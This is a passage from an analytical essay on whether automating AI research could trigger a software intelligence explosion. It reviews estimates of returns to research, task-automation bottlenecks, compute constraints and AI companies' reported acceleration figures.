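The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up with every gain and A reaches infinity at a finite date. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. Economists usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to software research, so growth speeds up when r is above 1. The AI Futures Model has an equation of the same form, with research taste in place of labour, which is why m had to exceed β in that model.

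The ratio is useful because researchers can estimate it from growth rates. If research labour grows at a steady rate, λ times the growth rate of labour eventually equals β times the growth rate of A. Software efficiency then doubles r times each time cumulative research effort doubles.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then r is 1.5. A doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which makes research 1.52 times as fast. The next doubling requires 1.32 times as much research, so it takes 87 per cent as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.2 and the third 4.5, and the infinite series of doublings takes just under four years in total. Returns to research labour are sublinear in this example, yet growth keeps accelerating. If λ is instead 0.9 and β is 1.2, returns to labour are almost linear, but r is only 0.75 and each doubling takes 23 per cent longer than the last.

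In the notation used earlier, with A as the measure of intelligence, p equals λ and c equals β − 1. The first example therefore has p = 0.6 and c = −0.6. A singularity requires p − c to be above 1, and here it is 1.2. Each additional unit of A takes less research as A grows, but each additional 1 per cent takes more, in proportion to A^0.4. Ideas can therefore keep getting harder to find throughout a runaway, if the workforce grows fast enough to compensate.

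### Ideas getting harder to find

The best-known evidence that β is positive comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. Their results include the eighteenfold rise in the research needed to double chip capacity, which Thorstad cited against Bostrom. They also found that, across the American economy, research input grew by about 5.2 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while productivity grew by 1.4 per cent. Assuming λ is 1, they put β at about 3.1 and r at about 0.32. At that β, each doubling of productivity takes 8.6 times as much research as the one before.

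Estimates for the whole economy imply that self-improvement would quickly lose speed if AI software behaved the same way, but the evidence behind them is weaker than it looks. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed the American data and could not rule out that the measured research input had no effect on productivity. Research input and productivity both rose so steadily that 67 years of data are only about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent observations. The data do little to show that research drives productivity, but anyone who already believes it does can still use them to estimate r. Erdil and colleagues get about 0.25 this way.

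### An estimate from chess

Chess has better data, because the developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, regularly publish measurements of its strength. Erdil and colleagues used 255 of these measurements, starting in 2013, and converted the Elo ratings into efficiency. Running Stockfish twice as fast raises its rating by about 99 points, so they counted a new version as twice as efficient if it played 99 points better on the same computer.

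They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, a network of computers that Stockfish's developers use to try out proposed changes. They then fitted λ and β to the whole record. Their model allows for occasional large jumps, such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to evaluate positions.

The best fit was λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which makes r about 0.83. Doubling the number of tests made progress 1.3 times as fast. With a constant number of tests, each doubling of efficiency took 1.4 times as long as the one before. If a system with these exponents did its own research, each doubling would take about 6 per cent longer than the last. The margin of error for r runs from 0.53 to 1.12, so r could be above 1.

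A simpler method gives a very different answer. It divides the yearly growth in efficiency, 55 per cent, by the yearly growth in the number of tests, 23 per cent, which gives an r of 2.4. This method works only if growth has settled into a steady pattern. A team of constant size still improves its software, so the method would give that team an infinite r.

Even the careful estimate has two problems. People may run more tests when they have promising ideas, so the ideas may cause the tests as well as result from them. Fishtest also measures computing rather than labour, so a λ based on it measures how much extra testing helps, which may differ from how much extra programmers would help.

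### Published estimates

Ho and Whitfill made further estimates for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), using the number of published papers to measure research input. Eth and Davidson combined evidence from several fields into one broad judgement in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) brings these estimates together with the value Davidson and Houlden used in their work on the size of a software intelligence explosion.

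| Estimate | Data | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson, Forethought | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |

All of these figures are well above the 0.32 for the American economy, but most of the ranges include values on both sides of 1. The estimate for language models is the most relevant to current AI, and its range lies just above that threshold. However, it rests on less data than the chess estimate. There are hundreds of measurements of efficiency for chess, but Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for language models. They had to assume steady progress, though they suspect it sped up with the arrival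 of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

Eth and Davidson's range depends more on judgement. They start from estimates by Erdil and colleagues, which include 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They add their own figure of about 4 for algorithms in general. They get it by dividing the typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by the growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, about 7 per cent a year. They advise particular caution about this figure. For chess, the same short cut gave almost three times the better estimate.

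Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimate of r upward for gains that the efficiency figures miss. Better prompting and tools can multiply the benefit of a better training method, and some improvements let AI do things it couldn't do before. They think each of these two effects could as much as double r. Both adjustments are plausible, but neither is based on a measurement of r.

### What r implies about speed

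Eth and Davidson describe an example in which one AI system writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, after which the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the second and third doublings need only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continued, infinitely many would fit into eight months. Each doubling needs more papers than the last in both cases, but the workforce also doubles each time, so progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two.

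Progress can be fast for a while even when each doubling takes longer than the last, as in the AI Futures Model. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and λ is 1, a 32-fold gain takes about ten months with an r of 0.7 and about ten weeks with an r of 3.

How much each doubling time shortens depends on λ as well as r. With an r of 1.5, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before if λ = 0.6, and 21 per cent less if λ = 1. An estimate of r alone can therefore show which side of the threshold a process is on, but it leaves the pace uncertain.

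### Measuring research input

Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring the research input at a single company, OpenAI, between 2022 and 2025. Its staff doubled about 1.2 times a year and its spending on computing about 1.9 times, while the efficiency of training language models doubled about 1.6 times. If staff are the only input, r is about 1.3. But researchers also need computing for their experiments, and Ho and Whitfill give it about two-thirds of the weight, to match its share of research spending. The combined input then doubles about 1.7 times a year, so the same estimate of software progress gives an r just below the threshold of 1.

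Counting only OpenAI's own inputs leaves out what it learned from everyone else. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique called residual connections that draws heavily on computer vision research. Counting only papers about language models would miss that work, but adding every computer vision paper would include a lot of research that never helped language models.

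The choice can change r a lot. Suppose software efficiency doubles every year, and so does the research staff of the leading companies. Measured against those companies, r is 1. But if their progress depends on a worldwide research community that doubles only every three years, r is 3. Ho and Whitfill think that including academic research would probably raise their company-based estimate, since universities have added researchers and computing more slowly than AI companies. But they note that outside ideas may be much less useful to these companies if those ideas don't work at the scale of the largest models.

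Most of the data also measure how much less computing developers need to train a system to a given level, but the number of AI workers depends on how much computing it takes to run each one, which could improve at a different rate. Developers can also use a better training method to make a more capable system rather than to save computing, but the equation then has to include a value for greater capability.

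### Progress that came from more computing

AI researchers made all of this progress while their computers were getting much more powerful. If larger experiments produced many of the improvements, some of the gains attributed to researchers came partly from hardware. The measured r would then be too high to apply to a software intelligence explosion, in which the amount of computing power stays fixed.

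More powerful computers may also have slowed the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Each new scale of computing opens up methods that were useless on smaller machines, and researchers can pick the easiest of these first. With fixed hardware, they would have to keep searching among methods suited to the same scale, and β could rise.

Forethought describes some ways around this. With better software, each experiment needs less computing, so the same chips can run more of them. Developers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could design experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. Still, Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 when hardware is fixed. This is a large concession, because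 it moves the threshold from the bottom of their range to the middle. How much a shortage of computing would slow AI researchers is a separate dispute, covered below.

### Extending the equation to full automation

The Jones equation was a model of economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but full automation could increase the number of researchers a millionfold within a few years. With λ = 0.6, the equation implies that this increase would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, so a doubling that used to take six months would take little more than an hour.

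A constant λ puts no limit on how many people can usefully work at the same time, so enough researchers could achieve any amount of progress in five minutes. That is hard to believe if progress depends on experiments that take days or on discoveries that build on one another. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits how much additional researchers can contribute. Ho and Whitfill think this version deals with the problem but is harder to estimate. Training each new system adds another delay, as in Ord's model.

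This objection mostly concerns the early jump in speed. A limit on parallel work might leave AI research only twenty times as fast as before, which could still be enough for a hard takeoff. The objection also applies to r, because a λ estimated from modest increases in staff may be too high for a workforce of millions. If λ fell from 0.6 to 0.3 while β stayed at 0.4, r would fall from 1.5 to 0.75.

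Eventually r must also fall, because a fixed set of chips can do only so much. At that limit r would be zero, since more research wouldn't help. Eth and Davidson see no reason for this limit to be close to the level at which AI first automates its own development. They argue that people are probably not the most intelligent beings possible, and that developers will probably use far more computation to train such an AI than a human brain performs before adulthood. This suggests that there would be room for improvement, but r could fall below 1 long before progress stopped.

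### Experiments to settle the question

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have got most of what they can from the historical data, and they propose experiments instead.

Researchers could measure how much software progress comes from better data by training models with each combination of old and new algorithms and old and new data, then comparing the four results. If better data accounts for most of the gain, a software intelligence explosion looks less likely, since good data may be harder for AI to produce than good code. An explosion would still be possible, because AI can also filter data, write new problems and check the answers.

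In another experiment, an organisation would randomly assign computing budgets to groups of researchers and compare how much each group improved its software. In the chess estimate, promising ideas may have attracted more testing, and random budgets would remove that problem. A similar experiment could estimate λ directly by varying the size of the teams, or the number of copies of an AI system working on a problem.

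They also suggest testing whether improvements found in small training runs still help in large ones. If they usually do, fixed hardware would be much less of an obstacle. But the most informative test requires a training run as large as those of the leading AI companies, which few organisations can afford. Even successful experiments would measure only today's researchers and AI, so applying the results to millions of AI researchers would still mean extrapolating.

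### More workers or better ones

All these estimates treat a gain in software as an increase in the number of workers, each as good as before. This makes research easier to model, but it leaves out how much more a smarter mind gets done, which IQ was supposed to show. A system could have an r of 2 because the compute needed to run each copy falls very quickly, even if making each copy smarter had little effect.

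This approach, like Davidson and Houlden's conversion of ability into extra researchers, implies that enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. Ho and Whitfill reply that even unlimited copies of GPT-2, an early language model that could barely hold a conversation, would probably have little effect on the world. The equation can be accurate for additional copies of a system that already does good research but inaccurate for copies of GPT-2.

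Eth and Davidson try to include intelligence by converting it into efficiency. They count an improvement as one doubling of software if it raises an AI system's research output as much as doubling the number of copies would. This definition is consistent, but it builds the returns to intelligence into the unit of measurement, so applying it requires knowing how many ordinary copies a smarter one is worth.

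Adding returns to intelligence could change which side of the threshold an estimate falls on. In the AI Futures Model, doubling effective compute improves research taste by about 19 per cent, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.25. If every doubling of A brought that improvement as well as twice as many copies, research output would grow as A^0.64 instead of A^0.39, using the exponents from chess. Since 0.64 is larger than the β of 0.48, growth would accelerate instead of slowing down. The example mixes figures from different fields and assumes that a company gets both benefits at once, but often it has to choose between them because a larger, smarter model usually costs more to run.

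If smarter AI is worth far more than additional copies, efficiency figures understate how much each improvement adds to research. But Ho and Whitfill point out that using A to measure intelligence could also lower r. Intelligence has probably grown much more slowly than effective compute, so the same research effort would have produced fewer doublings of A. Tadepalli instead proposes splitting r into two conditions, one for how efficiently AI does research tasks and one for how many it can do.

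## When only part of AI research is automated

The estimates of r assume that AI does all the research. At AI companies today, AI does some of the work and people do the rest, so the slower part can limit the overall pace. Suppose an improvement takes 100 days to develop, and AI makes 90 days of that work instantaneous but doesn't speed up the other ten. The improvement now takes ten days, a tenfold speed-up. A more intelligent AI can't increase that speed-up unless it also takes over some of the remaining work.

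Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work stays at its old pace and the rest becomes k times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times as fast. With s = 0.1, an AI that is ten times as fast as people at its share of the work makes the whole 5.3 times as fast. One that is a hundred times as fast makes it 9.2 times as fast, and one that is a million times as fast still falls just short of ten. Output therefore rises much less than in proportion to the AI's speed. But if AI takes over half of the remaining ten days' work, the limit doubles to twentyfold.

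### Moving people to the slow tasks

The tenfold limit assumes that nobody can speed up the remaining tasks, but a laboratory could reassign the people whose work AI has taken over. For example, a laboratory might have ten departments of ten people each and run one project at a time, with each project spending ten days in each department. If AI makes the work of nine departments instantaneous, a project takes ten days instead of 100. If the laboratory then moves the 90 people from those departments into the last one, and ten times the staff work ten times as fast, a project takes one day, which is a hundredfold speed-up. This might work if the last department reviews code, but not if it spends its ten days waiting for a model to train.

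Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a research team that reallocates its budget in this way. (He is not the Charles Jones whose equation economists use to estimate r.) The rate of progress in his model is a kind of average of the work done on many tasks, in which the slowest tasks count most. The team divides its spending between people and machines to progress as fast as it can.

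About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on things other than labour. If all of that pays for machines, a 1 per cent gain in the machines' productivity raises the rate of progress by only about a third of 1 per cent. In the notation used earlier, with machine productivity as the measure of intelligence, p is about 0.33, and it falls as the machines improve. Jones calculates the limit on the speed-up using the same kind of average as in Amdahl's law. Even infinitely productive machines would make progress only 2.25 times as fast, because people would still have to do their own tasks. If AI improves only half of the machine tasks, and equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators does the rest, the limit is 1.44 times.

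Taking over new tasks helps much more than improving the existing machines. If infinitely productive AI also took over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, progress could be four times as fast, and if it took over 90 per cent, 225 times as fast. That last figure is the laboratory's hundredfold gain multiplied by the 2.25-fold gain from improving the existing machines. To make research ten times as fast, AI has to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, however good it is at them. If it takes over 80 per cent, it only has to be about ten times as productive as today's machines.

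In this model, returns to intelligence are therefore strongly sublinear if a gain in intelligence only makes AI better at tasks it already does, but they can be very steep if the gain lets AI do new tasks.

Jones estimates the strength of these bottlenecks partly from an earlier study he co-wrote of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The typical field was close to the harmonic mean, the average used in Amdahl's law, but the study compared teams of people rather than machines. He also argues informally from economics. A computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as fast. He expects much larger gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design. AI research is partly software design, but researchers also have to train models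 to test their ideas.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Jones asks how much a given improvement in AI speeds up research. Tadepalli puts a similar set of tasks inside the self-improvement loop and asks whether the loop can sustain itself with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Two quantities describe the AI:

- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- Efficiency is the amount of work AI does on those tasks with each unit of computing.

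By these definitions, an AI that gets better at a task it could already do has become more efficient, not more capable. So Tadepalli still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a task, but no number of copies can do a task that the AI can't do at all.

The tasks are complements, meaning that extra work on one only partly makes up for too little on another. A thousand well-written training programs are of little use to a company that hasn't decided which to run. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far one task can make up for another. At σ = 0 it can't at all, and at any value below 1 the scarce tasks eventually limit total output. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from one of Epoch AI's economic models, because nobody has estimated σ for AI research itself. Jones's main example corresponds to 0.5.

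The table applies Tadepalli's formula to a company with 1,000 human researchers. It gives the company's research output as the number of researchers who would produce the same amount without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to 1,000 people | AI labour equal to 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 5,500 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 68,000 |
| 99% | 2,000 | 101,000 |

The top row shows why efficiency fails alone. If AI can do only half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour does not even triple output, because 1,000 people still have to do the other half. With unlimited AI labour, output approaches a ceiling of

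L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. For α = 0.5, the ceiling is about 5,900. Halving the share of tasks that only people can do raises the ceiling almost sixfold. The same people can then give each remaining task twice as much attention, and plentiful work on the other tasks makes up for some of the remaining shortage.

Greater capability isn't enough by itself, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. In the middle column, the AI labour is worth 1,000 people whether AI can do 50 per cent of the tasks or 99 per cent, so the total can't exceed 2,000. An AI that can do everything is of limited use if the company can run only a few copies. Efficiency gains let the company run more copies on the same chips, which has the same effect as adding AI researchers.

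Each condition has its own version of r. Efficiency returns are the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles. In the long run, research output can grow only as fast as the slower-growing of AI labour and the ceiling, so a software intelligence explosion requires both returns to exceed 1. If a doubling of research effort doubles the ceiling three times but AI labour only 0.8 times, growth slows down, however quickly AI learns new tasks.

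In this model, AI never takes over every task, but an explosion is still possible because the share of tasks that only people can do can keep shrinking towards zero. The outcome depends on how fast that share shrinks, which researchers can try to measure now.

### From task lengths to an automated share

There is no complete public list of AI research tasks, or of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli reports that Anthropic sorted its model development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each, but published only overall shares. Tadepalli therefore estimates the trend in capability from METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success.

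To convert a model's time horizon into an automated share of research, Tadepalli assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can do every task of up to eight hours and none that is longer. The automated share is then the share of all research hours that people spend on tasks of up to eight hours. How this share grows as the horizon lengthens depends on how research hours are divided between short and long tasks.

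For tasks above four hours, Tadepalli assumes a Pareto distribution, whose heavy tail means that very long tasks account for a substantial share of the work. The share of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k), with a central estimate for k of 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. If half of all research hours went into tasks longer than eight hours, about 20 per cent would go into tasks longer than 16 hours and 8 per cent into tasks longer than 32.

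METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power, which would not increase in a software intelligence explosion. With software progress alone, the horizon would have doubled about every 285 days. Research staff at the leading companies doubled about every 294 days, so each doubling of research effort brought roughly one doubling of the horizon. That cut the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5 and raised the ceiling about elevenfold, or 3.45 doublings.

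This estimate is weakest for long tasks, because it includes only 15 that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests can measure. Estimating any further rise in the automated share therefore requires extrapolating the curve to tasks that take weeks or months. METR's staff also chose the tasks, so the proportion of long ones reflects how they built the test as well as how researchers spend their time.

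If Tadepalli fits the curve to all tasks longer than one hour, instead of four hours, k falls to 0.52. Each doubling of the horizon then automates only 30 per cent of the remaining work, and capability returns fall from 3.45 to about 1.4. Keeping k at 1.31 but setting σ to zero lowers returns by almost the same amount. With both changes, returns are about 0.5, too low for an explosion. Real work by open-source programmers gives a higher k of 1.87, but METR had asked those programmers for tasks that would take at most two hours.

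A task's length may also be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. METR's tasks mostly have a clear goal and automatic scoring. Choosing next year's research programme might take a manager one afternoon, but it could be harder for AI than a programming task that takes a week.

### Results of the simulations

Estimating efficiency returns requires only two growth rates. Tadepalli estimates that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives an estimated return of 1.07.

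To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the inputs.

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of the simulations. In 37 per cent of them, capability was high enough for an intelligence explosion, but slow gains in efficiency prevented it. The reverse happened in only 7 per cent.

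A software intelligence explosion occurred in 49 per cent of simulations, with inputs drawn from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion. Wider or narrower ranges would change the share even without new evidence about AI. The comparison between the two constraints is more robust, since it depends only on which return is smaller.

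Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency is improving. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest improvement produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fastest fifth. Tadepalli's figure is a weighted average of four estimates that disagree widely. Half the weight goes to a study of the falling price of answering graduate-level science questions, which by itself would put efficiency returns at 1.36. Another study retrained older model designs to see which innovations had helped. Most of the gains came from changes that work better the larger the model, and the rest amounted to only about 9 per cent a year, which by itself would put efficiency returns at 0.1.

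The low figure could deserve more than its one-sixth weight, because the number of chips is fixed in a software intelligence explosion and developers could not rely on ever larger training runs to bring out the benefit of a new design. But the figure is for the computing needed to train a model, while the supply of AI researchers depends on the computing needed to run one.

Even if the central estimates are right, the acceleration would be very gradual. With an r of 1.07 and no duplicated work, each doubling of efficiency takes about 4 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes nine months, roughly the recent pace, ten doublings take about six years, compared with seven and a half at a constant pace. This meets Tadepalli's definition of an explosion but is much too slow for a hard takeoff, unless AI has already made research much faster by the time the explosion begins. Tadepalli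 also calculates that lowering efficiency returns by about 6 per cent would prevent the explosion.

The model can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, because it treats an AI that chooses experiments better than any human researcher as merely more efficient at that one task.

### Chips for experiments

In Tadepalli's model, the chips only run AI researchers. Those researchers would also need chips to test their ideas, and a shortage could stop an explosion even if both returns were above 1. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well research labour can replace the computing used in experiments in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

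Careful design and small trial runs can replace some large experiments, but testing an idea that works only in large models eventually requires training one. The elasticity of substitution between labour and computing measures how easily one can replace the other, as the earlier elasticity did for tasks. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips limits research no matter how much labour is added.

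Whitfill and Wu inferred the elasticity from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company responds to such a change by using a lot more computing per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. Their estimate was 2.58, meaning that a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of computing went with a 2.58 per cent rise in computing per employee.

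Another estimate counts large experiments instead of computing. As a company's best models grow, an experiment close to their size needs more chips, and the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

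If labour and computing start with equal weight and AI increases research labour a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, total research effort rises about 330-fold with an elasticity of 2.58. With an elasticity of 0.5 it only doubles, and with zero it doesn't rise. When the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires percentage gains to get easier as software improves, so that even a fixed team of people would progress faster and faster. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

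When research depends on large experiments, more efficient software doesn't remove the limit on how many a company can run. The company can run a given experiment on fewer chips, but it can also use the same chips to train a better leading model. An experiment at the new model's scale then needs as many chips as before. The number of experiments would rise only if the company stopped trying to test ideas at that scale.

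Both estimates come from the same weak data, 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially undermines the estimate of −0.10, because the number of large experiments a company can run depends on the ratio of research computing to training computing, which they held constant for every company and year.

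There is also reason to doubt the estimate of 2.58. If raw computing were the right unit, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. More data of the same kind might not settle the question, because the disagreement is over whether researchers need a certain amount of computing or a certain number of large experiments.

### What AI companies report

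AI companies publish figures on their own research that could show whether these bottlenecks exist in practice. Anthropic's figures are in *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026), and OpenAI's are in *Research acceleration* (2026). Google's are in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, and in The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Some of the figures show only how much the companies use AI, while others come closer to measuring what they get done.

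| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged, as of May 2026 | Usage |
| The Decoder | AI generates 75% of new code across Google | Usage |
| OpenAI | AI agents work 3.1 days for each day of human work, as of August 2026 | Usage |
| Anthropic | Engineers merge eight times as much code a day as in 2024 | Amount of code |
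| OpenAI | Experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026 | Number of experiments |
| Anthropic | Research staff think they produce four times as much as without AI | Output, as staff estimate it |
| Google | No significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research | Speed of the whole process |

The usage figures are weak evidence of how fast research is moving. If AI writes 80 per cent of the code but engineers spend as long checking it as they used to spend writing it, the work is no faster. Similarly, an agent that works for three days might do only what a person could do in an hour.

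Counts of code and experiments measure output more directly, but they are still ambiguous. Anthropic calls its eightfold figure for code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since AI can write more lines than a task needs. OpenAI's researchers had more computing power in 2026 than in 2025, so they might have run more experiments even without agents.

The fourfold estimate is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) found a similar problem when it tried to measure how much AI helps open-source programmers. Some reported very large speed-ups, but METR's earlier work had shown that such estimates can be quite unreliable. METR concluded that AI tools from late 2025 probably made programmers faster, but it could not say by how much. The developers and tasks missing from its experiment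 may have been the ones AI helps most.

When each person works four times as fast, the company as a whole may speed up much less. Suppose half of the time between one model and the next used to go into work that staff now do four times as fast, and the other half into training runs and experiments that still take as long as before. By Amdahl's law, the company develops models only 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic has already hit one such bottleneck, because its staff struggled to review code as fast as Claude wrote it. Employees also came up with far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue.

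OpenAI likewise says the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as its figures for code and experiments. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of researchers' time. High-level planning still accounted for a tiny share of what its agents wrote, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

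OpenAI's chips also seem to be scarce. When the company restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026 for security reasons, its reinforcement learning teams reduced the computing they gave to those models by 59 per cent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing. Researchers evidently had other uses ready for the chips, though this doesn't show how much slower their progress would have been without them.

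On some well-defined problems, AI already does much more than speed up human researchers. Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model could achieve when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and designed every experiment themselves. People did little beyond choosing the problem and the scoring method, but the agents' success depended on those choices. The solution also did not transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells.

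Google's finding is the least dramatic in the table and the only one about the whole research process. The company found that AI was automating some parts of research while people remained involved. According to The Decoder, human developers at Google still review the code that AI generates. If writing code was never the main constraint, one would expect heavy use of AI for coding without a faster overall pace. If coding took 30 per cent of development time and became four times as fast, the whole process would speed up by only 29 per cent.

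In November 2026, the month after Google published its safety report, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the quality and faster release of the Gemini 4 models. Google had released four of them in five weeks. He did not claim that the process ran without people.

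The two accounts may be compatible. Several releases in quick succession can be versions of the same underlying advance, so they don't show that capability is rising faster. AI could also be responsible for much of Google's recent progress even if the pace hasn't changed. If each improvement takes 30 per cent more work than the last, and AI lets researchers do 30 per cent more work in the same time, improvements keep arriving at the same rate. Without AI, they would have slowed down.
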